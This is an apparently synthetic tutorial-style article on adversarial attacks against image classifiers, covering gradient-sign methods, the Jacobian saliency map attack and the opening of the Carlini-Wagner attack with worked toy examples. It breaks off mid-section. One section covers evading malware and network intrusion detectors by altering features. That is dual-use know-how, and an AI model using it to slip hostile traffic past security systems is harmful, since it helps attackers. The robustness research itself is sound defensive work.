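# Four adversarial attacks for testing classifier robustness: the Jacobian saliency map, Carlini-Wagner, pointwise, and decoupled direction and norm attacks

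## Adversarial examples, distance measures and gradient-sign attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly gets it wrong. In image recognition, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* after finding such images for every network they studied. They compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, using pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half still got the right label. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

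An adversarial attack is a procedure for producing such images. The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, written δ. Some researchers run attacks because they worry about real attackers, others because they want to know how a model behaves at its worst. An attack searches for failures directly, while random testing is likely to miss rare ones. For example, if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

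The best-known attacks change every pixel by the same small amount, in a direction taken from the network's gradient. Other attacks, including the four described here, search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The Jacobian saliency map attack changes a few influential pixels as much as it can. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for keeping the correct label. The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) takes its direction from the gradient and adjusts the length of the perturbation separately. The pointwise attack starts from an image covered in noise and restores the original pixels one at a time, without using the gradient.

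### From pixels to a label

A greyscale image with n pixels is a list of n numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A neural network classifier turns this list into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Researchers treat these numbers as probabilities, and the classifier labels the image with the most probable class.

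Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on an image x whose correct class is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is near zero when the correct class has nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks toward zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas a gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss or a similar quantity. The attack needs the gradient ∇ₓL, whose entry for each pixel is the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all the entries in one pass.

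A classifier with three pixels and two classes is small enough to work through by hand. Take the image x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) and the function

g(x) = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.4

The label is A if g is positive and B otherwise. The logits are g/2 for A and −g/2 for B, so g is the gap between them. Here g(x) = 2.4 − 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.4. Softmax gives A a probability of about 0.80, and if A is the correct class, the loss is about 0.22. The attacker tries to reduce the gap from 1.4 to zero while changing the image as little as possible.

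### Three meanings of "as little as possible"

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three widely used measures of the size of δ. The L0 size is the number of pixels that differ, with each pixel in a colour image counted once even if more than one of its three channels has changed. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel.

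The L0, L2 and L∞ measures can rank the same two changes differently. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1, an L2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 and an L0 size of 784. Turning a single pixel from black (0) to white (1) gives a size of 1 under all three measures. The single-pixel change is therefore ten times as large as the first under L∞ but much smaller under L0.

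A limit on each measure permits a different kind of change. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly. Under an L0 limit, the attacker can change only a few pixels, but can set them to any brightness. Under an L2 limit, the attacker can spread the change across many pixels or concentrate it in a few, but large changes to single pixels use up the limit quickly because each pixel's change is squared.

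None of the three distance measures matches human perception, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness within such distance limits does not imply robustness against realistic attackers, who have no reason to respect them. The limits are still useful in practice because a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

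### Worst loss or smallest change

With a measure chosen, there are two different things to ask for. Both keep every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

- Fixed budget: choose a limit ε in advance, and find the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible.
- Minimum norm: find the δ with the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the label of x + δ is not y.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem in 2013 in its targeted form, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class. In the untargeted form, any wrong class will do. They approximated the solution because the exact one is hard to compute for a neural network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) centred *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* on the fixed-budget problem and built it into training. Their method finds the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss, then adjusts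 the weights to lower that loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) keeps this division, classing the gradient-sign attacks as fixed-budget and Carlini-Wagner and DDN, among others, as minimum-norm.

The two problems are closely related. If we knew for every ε whether the budget contains a misclassified image, we could solve the minimum-norm problem by finding the smallest ε for which it does. But the goal of the fixed-budget problem is a high loss, which doesn't always mean a wrong label. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, defend the loss as a guide by arguing that it is by definition larger for a misclassified input. This is true with two classes but can fail with three. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each, the label is right and the loss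 is 1.08. If it gives the correct class 0.45 and one rival 0.54, the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.80.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It replaces the loss by its straight-line approximation around x, so that a perturbation δ raises the loss by the sum of δᵢ times the i-th entry of the gradient. Under an L∞ limit each pixel may move by at most ε, independently of the rest. Each term of the sum is therefore largest when its pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign:

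x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

That costs one gradient computation. Anything that leaves the permitted pixel range gets clipped.

In the toy classifier, the gradient of the loss at x is about (−0.79, 0.40, −0.20), so FGSM darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second. Each unit of ε lowers the gap by 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. With ε = 0.1, the image becomes (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) and the gap falls to 0.7. The loss rises to 0.40, but the label is still A. With ε = 0.3, the image becomes (0.3, 0.8, 0.1), the gap falls to −0.7, and the label changes to B.

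The same addition explains why faint changes to real images can affect a classifier so much. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has n weights of average magnitude m, the gradient-sign perturbation shifts its output by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ size stays at ε. For logistic regression models, such as the toy classifier, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss further. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack also worked on nonlinear networks. At the same ε, one deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

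A deep network is only roughly linear near x, though, and a single long step can overshoot the region where the gradient is informative. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many short steps instead and computed a new gradient at each. This is the basic iterative method (BIM):

x′₀ = x,  x′ₖ₊₁ = Clip( x′ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x′ₖ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the permitted range. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, they set α = 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for ε = 8. In the toy classifier, BIM reaches the same point as FGSM because the signs never change between steps.

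Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form. Mądry and colleagues write it as the same update with a projection Π in place of Clip, where Π returns the nearest point of whatever set of images the attacker may use:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) )

For an L∞ limit, the projection is per-pixel clipping, so the formula adds nothing to BIM. In practice, they changed the starting point, restarting the attack from many random places within the budget. In one experiment they did this 100,000 times for a single image. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does. They added that their runs might have missed isolated, much higher peaks in the loss.

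None of these methods guarantees a wrong label. Kurakin and colleagues measured how often they succeed against the Inception v3 network, using all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Even at the smallest values of ε, FGSM halved accuracy. Accuracy then stayed about the same until ε = 32 (out of 255) and fell towards zero only as ε approached 128, by which point people could no longer recognise the images either. BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM did when ε was below 48, but raising ε further did not make it more effective.

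### Searching over ε

FGSM changes almost every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, even when a smaller change would be enough to change the label, because nothing in its formula favors smaller perturbations. Carlini and Wagner note that its inventors designed it to be fast rather than to produce minimal perturbations.

One can still get a distance from a gradient-sign attack by running it at several values of ε and keeping the smallest that changes the label, or by finding that value with bisection. In the toy classifier, ε = 0.1 is too small and 0.3 is larger than necessary. At the midpoint, 0.2, the image is (0.4, 0.7, 0.2), the gap is exactly zero and the label becomes B. Iterated attacks need a new run for each ε because their clipping depends on ε.

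This search finds the true L∞ minimum for a linear model but may not for a network because, as Wiyatno and colleagues observe, searching over ε with FGSM only tests points along the line defined by the signs of the first gradient. Bisection also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one ε will succeed at every larger one, which can be false on a curved loss surface.

It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared FGSM with their own minimum-norm attack, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves to the exact solution of that linear problem. For FGSM they used the smallest ε that fooled 90% of the images. Relative to the length of the image, the FGSM perturbations were on average five times as long as DeepFool's on a small MNIST network (1.0 against 0.2), and about 25 times as long on GoogLeNet, a large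 ImageNet network. Part of that gap must come from the set-up, because a single ε is larger than the easy images need, and Euclidean length puts a method that works under an L∞ limit at a disadvantage. But a factor of 25 is hard to attribute to the set-up alone.

### Three nearest images

For a linear classifier, the smallest change can be calculated with a formula instead of a search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive it by projecting the image onto the boundary between the two classes. The L2 distance is the gap divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and the L∞ distance is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

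The weights of the toy classifier are (4, −2, 1). In L∞ the distance is 1.4/7 = 0.2, and every pixel moves by that amount, which matches the FGSM result. In L2 the distance is 1.4/√21 ≈ 0.306. The perturbation is proportional to the weights, so the first pixel moves twice as far as the second and four times as far as the third. In L0 the distance is one pixel, because lowering x₁ by 0.35, from 0.6 to 0.25, is enough. Changing only x₂ or only x₃ would not work, because x₂ would have to rise to 1.2 or x₃ fall to −1, and both values are outside the permitted range.

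| Smallest in | Image | L0 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.400, 0.700, 0.200) | 3 | 0.346 | 0.200 |
| L2 | (0.333, 0.633, 0.333) | 3 | 0.306 | 0.267 |
| L0 | (0.250, 0.500, 0.400) | 1 | 0.350 | 0.350 |

Each measure has a different optimal image, and under any other measure one of the other images is closer. The L0 optimum is not unique, because any value of x₁ from 0 to 0.25 also changes one pixel and gives B. An attack that finds the optimum for one measure can therefore overstate the minimum distance in another.

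### Upper bounds and measures of robustness

For a real network, nobody knows the true minimum distance to an adversarial example. If an attack finds one at distance d, the nearest is at distance d or closer, so an attack can only give an upper bound on the minimum. An attacker who tries only FGSM with ε = 0.1 on the toy image finds nothing, even though an adversarial example exists at 0.2. Carlini and Wagner contrast attacks with mathematical proofs that no adversarial example lies within some distance. Such a proof gives a sound lower bound but is much harder to obtain.

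Robustness is therefore hard to establish by testing, because the failure of certain attacks does not show that all attacks would fail. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) run many attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. Its size is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Adding more attacks can tighten this bound, but it remains an upper bound.

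Two common summary measures are robust accuracy and the median adversarial distance. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under perturbations of size up to ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compute it from minimum-norm attacks as the share of images for which the distance d(x) found by the attack exceeds ε, and they plot it as a curve over all values of ε. The median adversarial distance is the perturbation size at which half the test images are misclassified. Schott and colleagues assign a distance of 0 to an image that the model misclassifies before any attack, and infinity to an image on which every attack fails.

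Suppose the distances found for five images are 0, 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 and infinity. The median adversarial distance is 0.2, and robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.1 and 40% at ε = 0.3. Weak attacks make both measures overstate robustness, because every failure counts in the model's favour. If a better attack found an example at 0.1 for the last image, the median would drop to 0.1 and robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 would drop to 20%.

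Robust accuracy also depends on the chosen ε. Scionis and colleagues tested values other than the reference values used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 17 defended models moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. The median perturbation size doesn't require choosing ε, but it is only one point on the curve of accuracy against ε and can hide differences elsewhere on the curve.

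What an attack finds also depends on the information it can use. A white-box attack can use the model's weights and gradients, so against the toy classifier it can read off (4, −2, 1) and compute the answer. A decision-based attack can use only the label that the model returns, so it would have to find by trial that darkening the first pixel to 0.25 turns A into B. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, since a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. But an attacker with full access may still use it badly. Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples remain close to the original inputs. A decision-based attack doesn't use gradients, so on a masked model it may find an example that FGSM, BIM and PGD have all missed.

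## The Jacobian saliency map attack: changing a few pixels completely

The L0 size ignores how far each pixel moves, so an attacker can move each chosen pixel as far as possible without increasing it. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea in the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA). The attack scores pixels by how much they would help push the image into a chosen wrong class, turns the highest-scoring ones fully white or fully black, and then scores the rest again. It is a targeted white-box attack, but it does not need the network's training data.

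### The Jacobian

The gradient-sign attacks use the gradient of the loss, which has one number per pixel. JSMA uses the Jacobian of the network's outputs, a table with one row per class and one column per pixel. The entry in row j and column i is ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the logit of class j changes as pixel i gets brighter. For an MNIST image the table has 10 rows and 784 columns. Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative, because they differentiate the first layer with respect to the pixels and then work forwards, layer by layer, to the output.

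The toy classifier has the logits g/2 for A and −g/2 for B, so its Jacobian is small:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Logit of B | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, point out that every loss gradient already contains the Jacobian. By the chain rule, the gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, multiplied by the Jacobian. With the cross-entropy loss, this is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, where each row's weight is the probability of its class, minus 1 if that class is the correct one. In the toy classifier, −0.198 times the row for A plus 0.198 times the row for B gives (−0.79, 0.40, −0.20), the same gradient that FGSM used.

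The addition loses the separate effect on each class. In a ten-class problem, brightening a pixel may raise the loss because it makes the digit look more like a 3, which doesn't help an attacker who wants an 8. The Jacobian gives the pixel's effect on the 3 and its effect on the 8 as separate values.

Papernot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. The network outputs 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), although both inputs round to (1, 0), so the correct output is 0 for both. The derivative with respect to the second input spikes sharply in that region and is nearly flat where either input is close to 0. An attacker can therefore use the derivative to find where a small change will have a large effect.

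### The saliency map

To move an image into the target class t, a pixel should raise the logit of t and lower the logits of the other classes. Two numbers measure this for pixel i:

αᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ,  βᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

If the attack brightens pixels, the saliency map gives pixel i the score

S(i) = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0,  and otherwise S(i) = αᵢ · |βᵢ|

An attack that darkens pixels reverses both sign conditions, so the score is 0 if αᵢ > 0 or βᵢ < 0, and |αᵢ| · βᵢ otherwise.

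Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the version that Papernot and colleagues tested scores pairs. It adds the pixels' α values, adds their β values, and applies the same conditions to the sums. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1 and fails because it slightly raises the other classes. Another has α = −0.5 and β = −6 and fails because it slightly lowers the target. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which passes with a score of 26.55. Groups of three or more would make the conditions even easier to meet, but there are many more of them to score.

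The two conditions are separate only because the map uses logits. Probabilities add up to 1, so a pixel that raises the target's probability lowers the total for the other classes by the same amount. With probabilities, β = −α for every pixel, so the two conditions become one and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest α. Papernot and colleagues chose logits because the softmax produces extreme derivative values, which made their saliency maps less accurate.

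### The loop

The attack repeats five steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels that is still in the search, and take the pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to 1, or to 0 when darkening.
4. Remove both pixels from the search.
5. Stop if the network now gives the target label, if the number of changed pixels has reached a preset limit, or if the search has run out of pixels. Otherwise go back to step 1.

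The size of the change in step 3 is adjustable. Papernot and colleagues found that with smaller changes the attack had to alter more pixels, so they chose the largest possible change.

This is a greedy search without backtracking. Each round changes the pair of pixels that currently has the best score, and the attack never undoes a change, so a pixel that helped in the first round stays white even if later changes have made it unnecessary. The scores can also be misleading, because a derivative describes the effect of a very small change to a pixel, but the attack may move the pixel across the whole brightness range. Both problems may cause JSMA to change more pixels than necessary.

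### The toy classifier

The toy image (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) has the label A and a gap g of 1.4. If the target is B, then α comes from the row for B and β from the row for A. The three possible pairs get these scores:

| Pair | Sum of α | Sum of β | Brightening score | Darkening score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

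When brightening, the attack has to choose pixels 2 and 3. The image becomes (0.6, 1, 1), and the gap is 2.4 − 2 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.0. The label is still A and only pixel 1 is left, so the attack fails. Brightening pixel 2 alone would have lowered the gap to 0.4, but also brightening pixel 3 raised it to 1.0.

When darkening, the attack picks pixels 1 and 3. The image becomes (0, 0.5, 0), the gap falls to −1.4, and the label changes to B. One pixel would have been enough, since darkening pixel 1 to 0.25 already gives B. The L2 size of the change is 0.72, about twice that of the best one-pixel change.

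Pairing pixels doesn't help here because the two logits change by equal and opposite amounts, so a pixel that fails one condition also fails the other. Pairing can help only when α and β are not exact opposites.

### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that labelled 99.41% of the MNIST test digits correctly. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network label each image as each of the nine other digits, 270,000 attempts in all. Each attempt could brighten at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attack brightens two pixels per round, so this limit allows 56 rounds and 112 pixels.

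The attack reached the target class in 97.10% of attempts. The successful examples differed from the originals in 4.02% of their pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second to make. Raising the limit hardly improved the success rate. These perturbations are small only in the L0 sense. Turning 32 black pixels white gives an L2 size of 5.7, twice that of shifting every pixel by 0.1, and an L∞ size of 1, the maximum.

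Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, with 3.62% of the pixels changed on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that erasing parts of the digit leaves the network with less information to classify. It may also matter that most of an MNIST image is already black, so there are fewer pixels to darken. On ten sample digits, with no limit on the number of changed pixels, brightening and darkening both succeeded for all 90 combinations of digit and target.

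They also ran the attack on a completely black image, once for each target digit. For targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the result was recognisable as that digit, which suggests that the saliency map finds pixels that matter for a class and not just quirks of the network.

Images of 0, 2 and 8 were the hardest to attack, and 1 and 7 were the hardest targets to produce. To predict this difficulty without running the attack, Papernot and colleagues proposed the "adversarial distance", which is 1 minus the share of pixels with a non-zero score in the first round. In the toy classifier, one of the three pairs has a non-zero score when brightening and two do when darkening. The adversarial distance is therefore 0.67 for brightening and 0.33 for darkening, and darkening is the attack that works. On MNIST, the average adversarial distance for each combination of digit and target broadly matched how hard that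 combination had been to attack. Despite its name, the measure reflects only the share of first moves that look promising, so it does not bound the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

The 97% success rate also doesn't hold for all similar networks. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran JSMA with the same pixel limit on a network of similar design and reached the target in only 87.34% of attempts on test digits. Their network was slightly more accurate, at 99.49% on the test set. When they trained another with a test accuracy of 98.94%, JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on the first 1,000 test digits. The same attack's success rate can therefore differ by about nine percentage points between two networks with similar accuracy.

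Training on adversarial examples from the attack helps a little. When Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 adversarial digits to the training set and attacked the retrained network, the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%. Combey and colleagues saw a similar drop in success rate, from 87.34% to 77.94%, after adding 20,000 JSMA examples.

### What people notice

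An adversarial digit should still look like the original digit to a person. Papernot and colleagues tested this with 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw original and altered images and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. They named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. For altered images, they were right about 90% of the time when at most 14.29% of the pixels had changed, and 71% of the time when more had changed. The main experiment used the same threshold, 112 of 784 pixels, as the limit for all 270,000 attempts.

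The study shows that people can still read the digit after the perturbation. It does not establish the paper's conclusion that people cannot perceive the perturbation, because nobody asked the participants whether an image looked altered.

A program can easily spot the changes. Papernot and colleagues found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in their adversarial digits than in the originals. *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence based on this weakness. L0 attacks tend to leave isolated pixels with extreme values, so the system finds these pixels and fills them in from their surroundings. A second network then compares the image before and after the repair to detect tampering. In the team's own tests on CIFAR-10, the system detected 99.7% of JSMA examples, and the repair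 alone restored the correct label for 96.1% of them.

### The cost of scoring pairs

An image with n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of values. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs, which a computer can score quickly. A 299 by 299 pixel colour photograph, the input size for Inception v3, has 268,203 values, counting each colour channel separately. That makes about 36 billion pairs, or about 2³⁶ if a program scores each pair in both orders, and the attack must score them again in every round.

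Computing the Jacobian adds to the work the attack requires. Sheatsley and colleagues note that this added work grows with the number of pixels times the number of classes, and that researchers have largely overlooked it when comparing attacks. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the Jacobian for one photograph has 268 million entries.

This explains why accounts of JSMA's speed disagree. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, describes the method as very slow, while Combey and colleagues recommend it for its speed. JSMA is fast on small images, where the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack changes fewer pixels but takes about 20 times as long. On large images the pair search makes JSMA impractical, and Combey and colleagues acknowledge that their improved versions have the same problem.

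### Non-targeted and Maximal JSMA

In the original attack, the attacker must choose which wrong class to aim for and whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, remove these choices one at a time.

The non-targeted version pushes the image away from the correct class and stops as soon as the label changes. It uses the same formulas as the targeted version. To brighten pixels, it uses the darkening map with the correct class in place of the target, because that map finds pixels that lower a class's score when brightened.

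Maximal JSMA scores every pair of pixels for every class and in both directions, then makes the change with the highest score. In the toy classifier, it would darken pixels 1 and 3 without the attacker having to know that brightening fails. It still moves both pixels of a pair in the same direction, so it cannot darken pixel 1 and brighten pixel 2 in a single round.

In one set of tests on undefended networks, Maximal JSMA changed fewer pixels on average than the targeted brightening attack on MNIST (14.1 against 17.9) but more on CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5). The comparison favoured the targeted attack, because Wiyatno and Xu tried it with every wrong class as the target and counted only the one that took the fewest rounds. Maximal JSMA got similar results from a single run.

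Wiyatno and Xu also tried changing pixels by 0.1 at a time, with a maximum of 0.5 per pixel. On MNIST, this reduced the average L2 size of Maximal JSMA's perturbations from 3.04 to 1.71 but roughly doubled the number of changed pixels, from 14.9 to 31.5. An attacker who wants to minimize L2 should therefore not saturate pixels, even though saturating them is the best choice for L0.

### Logits, probabilities and weights

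On the undefended MNIST network, the targeted brightening attack changed 52.0 pixels on average when it used logits and only 17.9 when it used probabilities. This goes against the advice of Papernot and colleagues, although they measured something different, the average over all nine targets. However, the version with probabilities almost always fails on networks trained with defensive distillation.

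Sources disagree about which version Carlini and Wagner introduced. Wiyatno and Xu credit them with the one that uses logits, while the survey *Adversarial Examples* credits them with the one that uses probabilities. The survey is right, because Papernot and colleagues state in their paper that they took the derivatives before the softmax.

Combey and colleagues give an example to help explain why plain logits do worse. Suppose the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and all others 0, and the attacker's target is the class at 0.49. The target only has to overtake the class at 0.50. But β sums the logit derivatives of all the non-target classes with equal weight, so the attack may change pixels to lower classes that have no chance of winning.

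Their weighted version multiplies each derivative in the sum by the probability pⱼ of its class:

βᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ pⱼ · ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

The weights come from differentiating the logarithm of the target's probability:

∂ log pₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − pₜ) · ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ≠ₜ pⱼ · ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

If a pixel has a positive α and a negative weighted β, both terms are positive, so brightening it slightly is certain to raise the target's probability, which the original map does not guarantee.

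The Taylor version also accounts for how far each pixel can still move by multiplying the derivatives for pixel i by 1 − xᵢ, the distance to full white. A pixel at 0.95 may have a steep derivative but can rise by only 0.05, and the original map does not include this limit.

Both changes helped in targeted attacks on test images. The changed values in this table are single colour channels for CIFAR-10, so they are not directly comparable with pixel counts:

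| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST values changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

The extra multiplications take almost no time, and the attacks finished sooner because they needed fewer rounds. On 1,000 MNIST digits, processed one at a time, the Taylor version took 2,797 seconds and the original took 3,964.

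Combey and colleagues applied the same idea to non-targeted attacks on a network that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. The non-targeted attack of Wiyatno and Xu succeeded on 91.35% of 1,000 signs and changed 20.66 values on average. The version with Taylor scores succeeded on 96.87% and changed 15.86. The running time fell from 3,604 seconds to 660, and the smaller number of changes can't easily explain such a large drop. Part of it may come from the programming, because Combey and colleagues had to write their own code for the older attack.

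All of these versions still use a saliency map followed by a greedy choice. Sheatsley and colleagues tested whether the map itself is a good idea by recombining the components of well-known attacks into 576 attacks, 192 of them for L0. On MNIST, JSMA ranked about 30th of the 192 by the L0 budget it needed to push accuracy below 1%, and the best combination needed 41% less. JSMA's saliency map held it back, since replacing it with a rule taken from DeepFool, or leaving it out, was almost always better. Unlike the original, however, their JSMA is untargeted, changes one pixel at a time and uses a modified map, so the result is weak evidence about targeted attacks that change pixels in pairs.

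### Programs and network traffic

Papernot and colleagues expected JSMA to be useful for inputs such as malware, which are harder to alter than images, but they did not test this. A malware detector may use features that are 1 if a program contains a particular function call and 0 if it doesn't. Shifting every feature by 0.1 would be meaningless, but an attacker could set a few of them to 1, perhaps just by adding calls that the program never uses.

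Much of the later work outside image recognition concerns network intrusion detection, where a classifier labels connections as normal or malicious from features such as their duration or size. Searching all pairs of features is feasible with this kind of data. One of the intrusion datasets that Sheatsley and colleagues use has 48 features, so there are only 1,128 pairs to search.

The altered features must still describe traffic that could exist, which is difficult because packets have to follow a protocol and their timing and sizes depend on one another. An attacker therefore cannot set one feature to its maximum and leave the rest alone. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) reviews several studies that used JSMA against intrusion detectors. It finds that one did not explain how it kept the traffic valid, another did not address validity,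 and a third built the constraints of network traffic into the attack.

JSMA did poorly in a recent comparison of eight attacks. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used the attacks to disguise malicious traffic records from a neural network, then tested whether the same altered records also fooled other detectors. The second test matters because real attackers seldom have access to the detector they face. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool had median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88 across the detectors, while JSMA and the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner had the lowest medians of the eight.

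One possible reason is that JSMA stops as soon as the network it is attacking changes its label. Combey and colleagues found that stopping at that point often gave poor results when they wanted their traffic signs to fool a network they had no access to, so they made the attack keep changing values up to a fixed number. With 5% of the values changed, the non-targeted Taylor attack fooled the substitute network on 99.9% of the signs and the real target on 77.9%. But stopping early cannot fully explain Alatawi's result, because DeepFool also aims for the smallest change that works, and it transferred well.

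The comparison also omits the number of features each attack changed, which JSMA is designed to keep small. Alatawi reports only how often each attack succeeded. FGSM and PGD usually change nearly all the features, so an attacker who controls only a handful could not use them without modification. Alatawi altered the numerical records and not the traffic behind them, so none of the eight attacks had to produce real packets.

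## The Carlini-Wagner attack: trading perturbation size against misclassification

Carlini and Wagner published three targeted white-box attacks in 2016, one each for L2, L0 and L∞. The attacks keep readjusting the pixels, by any amount, to make the perturbation smaller, whereas JSMA never undoes a change. Carlini and Wagner wanted to test defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped the earlier attacks, and all three of their attacks broke it.

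### Replacing the label condition

The targeted minimum-norm problem requires the classifier to give x + δ the label t. A gradient-based optimiser can't use the label directly, because the label changes only at decision boundaries and its gradient is zero almost everywhere else. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a function f that changes gradually with the pixels and is at most 0 exactly when the label is t.

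They then turn the condition f ≤ 0 into a cost. The L2 attack looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size and c is a positive constant that sets how much weight misclassification gets relative to size. Szegedy and colleagues had already minimised a sum of this kind in 2013, with cross-entropy as the second term. Carlini and Wagner tried alternatives for each part of the method and kept what worked.

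The function they settled on is the logit difference:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0 )

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the non-target classes. While it exceeds the target's logit, f is the difference between the two. Otherwise, f is zero and only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce. Unlike JSMA's β, f depends on only one non-target class, the one with the largest logit.

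### The sum in the toy classifier

If the target is B, then f is simply max(g, 0), because g is the gap between the logits of A and B. While g is positive, the sum is smallest at

δ = −(c/2) · (4, −2, 1), which gives g = 1.4 − 10.5c

With c = 0.1, the image becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0.35) and g is 0.35, so the label is still A. The attack fails even though the optimiser has found the true minimum of the sum, which is 0.0875. Moving the image all the way to the boundary would raise the sum to 0.0933.

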